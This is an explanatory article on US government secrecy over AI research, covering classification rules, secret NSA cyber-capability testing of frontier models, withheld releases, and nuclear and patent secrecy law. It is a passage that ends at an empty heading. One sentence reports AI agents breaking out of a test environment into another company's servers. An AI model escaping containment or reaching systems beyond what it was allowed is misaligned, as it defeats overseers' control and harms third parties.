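# Government Secrecy over AI Research: How It Works and What Brings It On

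## What can be kept secret in AI research, and by whom

Government secrecy over AI research is the use of state authority to keep knowledge about artificial intelligence from spreading. A government can classify the knowledge, pass a law that forbids disclosure, require a license to export it, or ask researchers to withhold it. States have long used all of these methods for nuclear weapons and cryptography. AI is a harder case because private companies do most of the leading work with investors' money, and much of what they produce is mathematics. This raises the question of whether a government may stop a private laboratory from pursuing or publishing mathematics.

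*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-driven research on code-breaking at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's eavesdropping and code-breaking service. The NSA has disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), by the cryptographer Grubbs, reports that the agency says its work with the companies protects them from foreign spies.

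Some kinds of AI knowledge are much easier to keep secret than others, so even where the law allows a government to restrict AI research, whether secrecy would achieve anything depends on what the government is trying to hide.

### What a laboratory has to hide

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A company sets the weights through training, in which thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers until the model does well at predicting text or completing tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Newer models usually overtake it within a year, and secrets about it then lose much of their value.

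**Model weights.** A model's weights are stored in a computer file, and whoever holds the file can run the model without paying for the training. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. The hard part is getting access, which requires a way into the company's machines or help from an employee. The file is also large, so it takes longer to move than a memo. A rival would never arrive at the same numbers independently, but one with enough chips and skill can train a different model that does the same things. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information that British and American government institutes for AI testing might pass to foreign partners, and puts weights in the most guarded class. Leaked weights could help a competing state catch up and could give malicious groups a tool to misuse. Some companies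 deliberately release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no later order can recall those copies.

**Algorithmic insights.** An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run models better, for instance a change to the training procedure that gets the same performance out of fewer chips. It may fit into a few sentences. Researchers who change employers take it with them without copying any files, and may not be able to say which parts of their working habits belong to the old firm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development, rightly lists the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems. Better server security helps protect weights, while protecting an insight means restricting whom a company hires, what its staff may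 discuss, and where they may work next. Competing laboratories could also rediscover the insight at any time, since they work on the same problems with similar tools.

**Findings about dangerous capabilities** are discoveries that a model can do something harmful, or harmful results it has already produced. The weaknesses behind the cryptography dispute are one example. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) counts at least three companies that reported unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics, Google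 to a lesser extent than the other two.

So rediscovery has already happened, and inside one country. The security expert Christopher Soghoian drew the obvious conclusion when he told Reuters, as Geo News reports, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." VandeHei describes a different worry among intelligence officials, that China could steal the work and use it to make progress of its own. Both views can be right, because stealing a discovery saves time even if a rival would eventually make it independently. The value of secrecy is then the extra time the rival needs, which is uncertain. A source in the Reuters story pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, but that figure compares models in general and is weak evidence of how fast anyone could repeat a particular discovery. A rival might need longer, because the work also takes expertise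 and a great deal of computing power, or less time if it knows where to look.

Knowledge of where to look is itself a secret, and it is hard to keep. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results can steer competitors or malicious actors toward research they would not otherwise have thought promising. The government could not avoid hinting at the cryptographic weaknesses, because it had to tell people to replace their encryption, which it did on December 2, 2026. By December 7, according to Grubbs's timeline, The New York Times had named elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of methods, as an area of concern. The companies have withheld their methods and their "exact discovery timelines", presumably because a rival could use the dates to estimate how much work the discovery took.

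**Test methods and results.** Companies and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. A general standard, such as a rule about which models to test, reveals little, and Thurnherr would share it freely. Detailed methods are more sensitive. They can include the exact tasks and the techniques for drawing out an ability that a model does not show when simply asked, and a malicious reader could use those techniques to draw out the same ability. A written method is easy to copy, and a skilled tester elsewhere could probably devise something similar.

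How closely test results should be guarded depends mostly on timing. Thurnherr places the results of pre-release tests in the most guarded class until the model comes out, because they could help commercial competitors and rival states. After that they fall into a gray area, reasonably, since outsiders can run their own tests once a model is on sale. Detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies also belong in the most guarded class, because describing how thieves got in helps other thieves.

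**The existence of an unreleased model** can stay hidden for some time, though one sentence from one employee is enough to reveal it. VandeHei reports that talks between the government and the laboratories about encryption began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without public explanation. The companies' joint statement mentions unreleased models but doesn't name them. Outsiders can only guess that such a model exists from a company's chip purchases or the pace of its earlier releases. The secret usually ends when the company releases the model to sell it. If the company keeps the model for its own use, or an agency talks it out of a release, nothing forces disclosure.

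### Company confidentiality and state secrecy

A company protects all of these things for its own reasons. It limits access, writes confidentiality into employment contracts, and can sue under trade-secret law, which covers theft and breach of confidence but not independent discovery by a competitor. It can also choose at any time to publish the paper, release the weights or brief a foreign government, subject to other laws. According to the joint statement, the two companies restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but the statement mentions no government order.

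State secrecy takes that choice away. Once the government classifies information, formally marking it as harmful to national security if disclosed, only the government can release it, and anyone who discloses it without permission risks prosecution. Access requires a need to know and a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check. These rules apply even to the person who wrote the work. A source in a Reuters story carried by Geo News said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. Under the clearance rule that the NSA is reportedly considering, companies with foreign experts on staff would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. Reuters could not determine whether the agency intends the proposals as formal requirements.

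Companies can also keep their research secret from the government. Thurnherr notes that companies may withhold information from a testing institute if no law compels them to share it, and that an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. A government that wants to keep AI research from its rivals therefore depends first on companies telling it what they have found.

A company may also keep research secret because a government agency asked it to. Legally, this is still company confidentiality, and the company may change its mind, but a firm that sells to the government or expects to be regulated by it has reasons to comply. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seems content with the arrangement for encryption. He told a podcast that the government is right to decide "who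 sees what when". An outside researcher cannot tell whether a company or a state is withholding a result, and so does not know whom to ask for it or where to appeal.

### The American default

The United States has had a written policy on the openness of science since September 21, 1985, when the Reagan administration, worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily "published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial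 or security reasons.

The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control, agencies are to impose it by classifying the research. Each agency must decide whether the work needs classifying before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically after that. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An agency therefore cannot impose a vaguer duty of discretion on researchers whose work it has not classified.

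The directive offers little protection to a frontier AI company because it covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It doesn't protect number theory research that a company funds itself, though it gives the government no power over that company either. Most of a frontier AI company's work is also proprietary, which puts it outside the directive's definition of fundamental research.

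Whether a mathematical paper is protected is less clear and depends on the wording of the definition. Under the original definition, the test is whether results of that type are *ordinarily* published. Stanford's guidance page *Fundamental Research* (2021) instead describes research where the resulting information "is to be shared broadly", so the test is the plan for the particular project. On that reading, a laboratory that decides not to publish a theorem has removed it from the protected category.

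NSDD-189's exception for statutes is also wide, because Congress can restrict unclassified research by passing a law. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, welcomed the directive but found that its text and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers left a loophole for renewed control. Anyone who invokes NSDD-189 on behalf of a private AI laboratory is relying on its spirit rather than its wording.

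NSDD-189 still appears to be in force. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote in 2001 that the directive had not been revoked. In 2008 the Department of Defense cited it in *Contracted Fundamental Research*, a memorandum to the military departments, and attached a copy. The Association of American Universities posted the memorandum under the heading *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford's page, updated in May 2025, still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research.

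The evidence that the 1985 directive still applies in 2026 is indirect. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, describes American research as open and tells agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps experts from contributing. It also calls for tighter vetting of research proposals and a ban on fundamental research money for companies on a US list of Chinese military companies, which the Department of War had already ordered for its own awards in January. These measures limit who may receive federal money but do not stop grantees from publishing, so they do not contradict the 1985 directive. No repeal is known, but a president could withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

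### The instruments

NSDD-189 names classification as the tool for keeping federally funded science secret. The government must use other tools for research it did not fund. The Commerce Department, which administers most export controls, has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography, and the Reuters story notes that governments have rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science. The table summarizes the position in the United States.

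| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | Does it reach research done without government money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The president and officials with delegated authority | Government staff, contractors and others who receive the information under a duty to protect it | Generally no, unless the government owns or controls the information |
| Secrecy by statute | Congress, which sets the subject; agencies apply the law | Anyone the statute covers, including private inventors | Yes, within that subject, such as nuclear weapons or inventions in patent applications |
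| Export control | Mainly the Commerce Department, under powers from Congress | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national at home | Yes, but the rules generally exempt published research |
| Request | The agency asks and the company chooses | Nobody, in law | Yes, as far as the company agrees; three companies did, according to Geo News |

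## Classified information and the secret tests of new models

Classification covers what the government learns about an AI company's models, but not most of what the company discovers with its own money. Since June 2026, the US government has been building a system of secret tests for new models. It has also asked at least one company to limit a release, and Axios reports that it has held back other releases.

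### What the government may classify

The rules for classification come mainly from an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch and not a law passed by Congress. The current one is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. No replacement is known. Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

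1. The official has "original classification authority", meaning written power to classify something for the first time.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it for the government, or has it under its control.
3. The information fits one of eight categories. Those closest to AI are cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
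4. The official judges that a leak could reasonably damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if a leak would cause "damage", Secret if the damage would be "serious" and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they are in doubt about which level applies.

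The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials the president designates can classify information, and they can delegate this power to others in writing. Many more people mark documents as classified, because anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry its marking over to the new document and needs no special authority to do so. For example, a two-line email about a classified test result is also classified.

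When officials classify information, they must set a date or event for its release. If they can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Ten years is far longer than most secrets about a frontier model stay valuable. The order requires agencies to declassify information once it no longer meets the standard for classification, but this depends on someone noticing.

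The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Nor may they classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". That protection doesn't cover basic research with a clear connection to national security, such as a theorem that weakens common encryption. If a private mathematician proves such a theorem, the main obstacle to classification is that the government doesn't own the proof.

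Courts offer little help with a bad classification decision, since the order creates no rights that a person could enforce against the government. People with authorized access can challenge a classification inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they may not know that the information exists.

### Clearances and contracts

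Access to classified information requires a clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A 1994 law, codified in the U.S. Code under the heading *Procedures* (2014), requires the president to set binding procedures for access.

A researcher can get a clearance only if an agency or an employer with classified work puts them forward. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances and past conduct, investigators check the answers, and an agency decides. After signing a nondisclosure agreement, the person sees only the classified information that a specific task requires. Clearances generally go only to US citizens. This is a serious obstacle for AI laboratories with many foreign researchers, and it is one reason the reported plan to require clearances for some cryptography research alarmed people.

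A company also needs its own clearance and a sponsor, which can be an agency or an already cleared contractor. The government checks for foreign ownership or influence, clears the senior managers and signs a security agreement with the company. If the company will keep classified material on its premises, it also needs approved rooms and computer systems. Each classified contract comes with a written specification of which information is classified and at what level. Defense contracts often require the company to get approval before publishing even unclassified results.

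No specification can cover every discovery. If a contractor's engineer finds something that seems to need classification, the engineer must protect it as though it were already classified and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Contractors who leak can lose their access to classified information, and therefore their classified business, and can face criminal penalties under other laws.

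These duties begin with an agreement, a contract or a grant. A researcher who has none of these and has never received classified information has no duties under the order.

### How the definition applies to AI research

Suppose a laboratory uses investors' money to develop a training method that halves the number of chips needed for a frontier model. The method is a technological matter, and officials could easily describe the damage if a rival army got it. The government still can't classify the method, because it did not pay for it and does not own or control it. If the NSA had already invented and classified the same method, the agency's version would stay secret, but the laboratory could publish its own.

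The weak point is that the order does not define "control". Its definition of government records comes closest, covering papers held by a contractor, licensee or grantee if the terms of the contract, license or grant put them under an agency's control. Read that way, control comes from specific terms and not from the government's general power over companies. Future licenses for frontier models could include such terms, so a licensing law might extend classification to private AI research even if the law never mentioned classification.

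If the laboratory develops the same method under a defense contract, it produces the method *for* the government, and an official can classify it. The ban on classifying basic research would be little help, since a training method is closer to engineering and the military customer makes the connection to national security clear. It is difficult to separate the contract work from everything else, because the laboratory brings ideas it paid for itself and its engineers take new ones back to commercial projects. If the contract separates the two badly, the company might be unable to use its own idea in its products.

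A government test result about a private model is easier to classify because the government produced it. The government can classify the result as information about the capabilities of a system, while the model and the company's own test results remain unclassified. The company may then publish a reassuring result while a less reassuring official one stays secret. Cleared employees who have seen the official result could not correct the public account.

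The hardest case is a finding that a company voluntarily gives to an agency, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found. The agency can classify its own analysis of the finding and arguably the copy it received, since it now holds that copy. But sharing a discovery does not make it government property, so the company should remain free to publish its original unless it agreed otherwise when it shared the finding. In practice, the company's cleared staff may then join classified meetings on the subject, after which they can't easily prove which parts they already knew. A company would be wise to settle these terms in writing before it sends anything.

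### The secret tests

The government's tests of frontier models used to be mostly civilian. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 cyber defense organizations, as Breaking Defense reports in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

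The White House then drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days of early access to such models. President Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which shortened the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" that would let laboratories comply without delaying releases.

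Section 3(a) of the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to create a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and this one measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", or how good it is at hacking. The agencies also set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed it and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored.

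Under section 3(b), the agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the order places this period before the release to trusted partners. Many accounts instead describe it as a period before public release.

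Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of this is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He is right about the label, although the order attaches no duty to it. Any consequences would have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, insurers or another agency with the power to impose them.

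Section 3(c) addresses the worry about compulsion by providing that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) overstates this clause by describing it as an explicit prohibition. The clause only makes clear that section 3 doesn't grant that power, and it doesn't affect the government's powers under other laws. The order, like its 2009 counterpart on classification, also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

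The NSA also has its own interest in these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August, "We want access to all the models", and Defense One notes that this could mean using them as well as testing them. Citing The New York Times, it also reports that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. So the agency that judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking might also use the model for hacking. No evidence has emerged that this has biased a decision, but outsiders would have trouble finding any because the tests are secret.

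Early access also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also points out that voluntary participation leaves gaps if major developers don't take part.

### Models held back before release

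Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) quotes OpenAI's June 26 announcement that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on". *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the model as "waiting for government approval".

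Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch, twelve days after the preview began. The public release followed that month.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that the program is therefore voluntary "in name only". The timing supports this, and Altman's words show that the request changed the company's plans, but not that he feared punishment. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate with a government that buys its products. Either way, it changed a release at the government's request without any public order a court could examine.

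VandeHei reported in Axios on December 6 that several models had been rejected or withdrawn, so there may be more cases. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, which he regards as sensible government. He doesn't name the models or their developers, or explain what legal power the government used. It is also unclear whether "several" includes the Anthropic and OpenAI models from June. If the government did "reject" a model under a voluntary program, either the company chose to accept the rejection or the government relied on some other authority. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI, according to Barrett. The OpenAI case is well documented because the company announced it, but the wider claim rests for now on one journalist's unnamed sources.

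### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed selected companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those three had already reviewed a draft, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

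The public's information comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing that draws on the same reporting, adds that during the 30-day review the model would sit in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it and restricted access for the developer's own employees. The restriction on employees goes well beyond the executive order, which only provides for government access. It would hamper a laboratory that improves its models by using them, as most now do.

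Open-weight models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption suits the administration, which wants the world to adopt American open models. It makes less sense as security policy, because open-weight releases are the only kind that nobody can undo.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) of August 7. It sent the request to four agencies and sued them on September 1. By then only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

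The suit asks for the framework, which by all accounts isn't classified, and not for the classified benchmarks. The records law exempts information that is "properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*, so the government needs another exemption to withhold an unclassified framework. It could try to classify the text now, but the White House's 2009 order allows that after a records request only document by document, with a top agency official personally involved.

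In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus learned little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The lead lawyer for Protect Democracy told him that the group would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for more records. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

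There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A published test would also let developers train a model to score just below the threshold.

None of this explains why the framework itself is secret, and the administration has barely tried to justify the secrecy. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official in Axios, who said that the framework's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no reply. Officials had told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.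 VandeHei, whose sources seem to be good, wrote in December that it was "not entirely clear" why the administration keeps its heavier oversight hidden.

Objections to the secrecy come from across the political spectrum. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two critics who want different rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute attacked a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Neither can check whether the existing rules are strict, lax or fairly applied. Protect Democracy argues that secrecy also prevents judicial review: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The Center for American Progress worries about favoritism, and gives the hypothetical example of a president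 secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election. The framework's secrecy would make this hard to detect.

The secrecy may also undermine the program itself. Semafor reports that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know nothing about, and these would be the smaller firms that the government probably knows least about. Outside safety researchers also lack information about the review. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers. Protect Democracy notes that the researchers now working on that failure can't tell whether the government tests for it.

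The administration could meet most of these objections without revealing any test questions. It could publish who decides, how long a decision may take, how a company can contest it and how many models the government has asked companies to hold back. Hickok draws a comparison with the regulation of medicines and cars, where the criteria are public and courts or outside experts can later examine the records. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

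Others want to move the work out of the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI take the lead. But a civilian agency may also keep its work secret. Within days of the June order, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Senator Budd's office wrote to the government about these reports in its *CAISI Letter* (2026).

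## Laws that make private research secret

Classification generally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two American statutes can also bar researchers from disclosing their own work, even if they have never taken public money or signed an agreement with an agency. One covers nuclear energy and the other covers inventions described in patent applications. Neither covers much AI research today, but some people see the nuclear statute as a model for a law that would.

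### The Atomic Energy Acts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took nuclear energy away from the Army, which had managed the building of the first atomic bombs, and gave it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a legal category of information called restricted data. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, gives the original definition, which covered any data about how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce fissionable material, and how to generate power from it.

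Congress replaced the act in 1954 but barely changed the definition. The current definition, on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy.

Information becomes secret under the executive order on classification when an official decides it should be, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". The government decides only whether to release it. This applies no matter who produced the data, so a physicist with no government connection who works out a new bomb design at home has created restricted data, and may not be allowed to keep the notes without a security clearance. The act forbids passing the idea to someone who isn't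 authorized to receive it, but doesn't forbid having it.

Congress first considered a narrower bill, Senator McMahon's draft of December 1945, which would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for controlling both.

Data leaves the category when the government declassifies it, which is now the Energy Department's job. The 1946 act allowed declassification only if publication would not harm national security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would create "undue risk", which allows some risk. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section after it require continuous review of what can be released. If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to its release,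 and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into ordinary military secrecy, and can later return weapon-design information to the category.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses restricted data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine, according to FindLaw's copy of the section. Someone who shares restricted data without such intent or reason to believe commits neither offense, but the government can still ask a court to stop publication, as it did with *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

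By Quist's account, that was the only time the government had sued an unwilling private party over restricted data. Usually it asked, and people complied, more readily because the request had a law behind it. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, when the Commission asked them to.

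The Energy Department has since softened the rule for private researchers. Under a 1998 regulation, only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as restricted data, personally and in writing. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned a process for separating isotopes with lasers. This procedure is somewhat inconsistent with the idea that the data was secret from birth, but private researchers can at least learn from it whether the government considers their data secret.

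### The Invention Secrecy Act

The second statute, from 1951, made wartime powers over patents permanent. According to Nestor's law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the existing secrecy orders and expose the inventions they covered.

Patent office staff first screen each application against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, and the last version that outsiders can read dates from 1971. That version includes solar generators and inflatable boats alongside chemical weapons, so inventors have little chance of guessing whether their work is on the current one. They can't avoid screening by filing abroad first, because they need a license to do that.

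If the patent office thinks that publication might harm national security, it shows the application to the defense agencies, and everyone who reads it must sign a dated record. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets the test for a secrecy order. An agency must conclude that disclosure *would* harm national security if the invention is private, but only that it *might* if the government has a property interest in the invention. Once the agency reaches that conclusion and notifies the patent office, the office must issue the order.

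The patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The loosest lets the inventor use the technology widely but forbids disclosures that would break export law. Another requires the inventor to treat the application's contents like any other classified material. The third is a general order for everything else. Under all three, the office continues to examine the application but will not publish it or grant a patent.

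An order lasts one year, but the office must renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires it. In wartime, an order runs until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force for nearly three decades.

An inventor can petition the patent office to lift a secrecy order, but the office forwards the petition to a defense agency for a decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. The office expects only about five petitions a year.

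Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for the government's own use of the invention, but only after the patent office has told them that their application would otherwise have succeeded. The agency may settle the claim in full. If the agency and the inventor can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Proving how much money an invention would have made is difficult when nobody was allowed to see it. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes *Constant v. United States*, in which the court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licensing deals could justify a claim, but the inventor lost after trial because the evidence was speculative. Nestor reports that a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

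Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order by disclosing an invention can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor may also lose the invention and any claim to compensation.

The figures below for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office data. The 2025 figures have weaker sources. *Your patent sucks*, a video by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives the total number of orders in force and the number of new orders on private inventors. The numbers issued and lifted come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page dated earlier than the figures it gives. The two sources are consistent, since adding the 102 orders issued to the 2024 total and subtracting the 30 lifted gives Hansen's total of 6,543.

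| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at end of year | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

Most orders apply to inventions that the government made or paid for. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, its first since at least 2020.

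### How the two laws apply to AI

The training method that halves the number of chips needed for a frontier model has nothing to do with nuclear energy, so it isn't restricted data. If the laboratory applied for a patent, an agency could decide that publication would harm national security and have the method made secret. But the laboratory has good reasons not to apply. A patent application must explain an invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and a company would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method inside its own data centers. If the laboratory keeps the method as a trade secret instead, there is no application to screen and so no secrecy order, and the laboratory can still publish the method whenever it likes.

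Even a laboratory that wants a patent can get around the law, perhaps by accident, by publishing first. American patent law lets inventors apply up to a year after they publish, and Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 made this easier, particularly for disclosures abroad. A secrecy order achieves very little once the method is in a public paper. Nestor would narrow the exceptions for inventions that receive secrecy orders and give inventors more warning about which subjects are sensitive. These changes might help with inventors who publish too early, but not with a laboratory that never files for a patent.

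A file of weights is even less likely to fall under the patent law. A patent application explains how to make something, and a company can describe a training method without disclosing the resulting weights. Weights aren't normally restricted data either. A model that can work out new details of nuclear bomb design may be an exception. Its answers would arguably be restricted data as soon as it generated them, since the definition doesn't depend on who or what produced the data. The criminal penalties also extend to items "involving or incorporating" restricted data, so the government could argue that the weights themselves qualify. That argument appears to be untested, but if it succeeded, every uncleared engineer with access to the weights would have a legal problem.

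Neither law covers an AI-written proof that weakens a cipher. The proof isn't nuclear research, and the United States doesn't grant patents on mathematical results as such. A company could try to patent a code-breaking procedure based on the proof, and the NSA could then request a secrecy order, but a company worried about misuse probably wouldn't apply. So neither law would let the government suppress the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, which may be one reason the NSA reportedly had to ask for a pause.

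### The proposal for an AI equivalent

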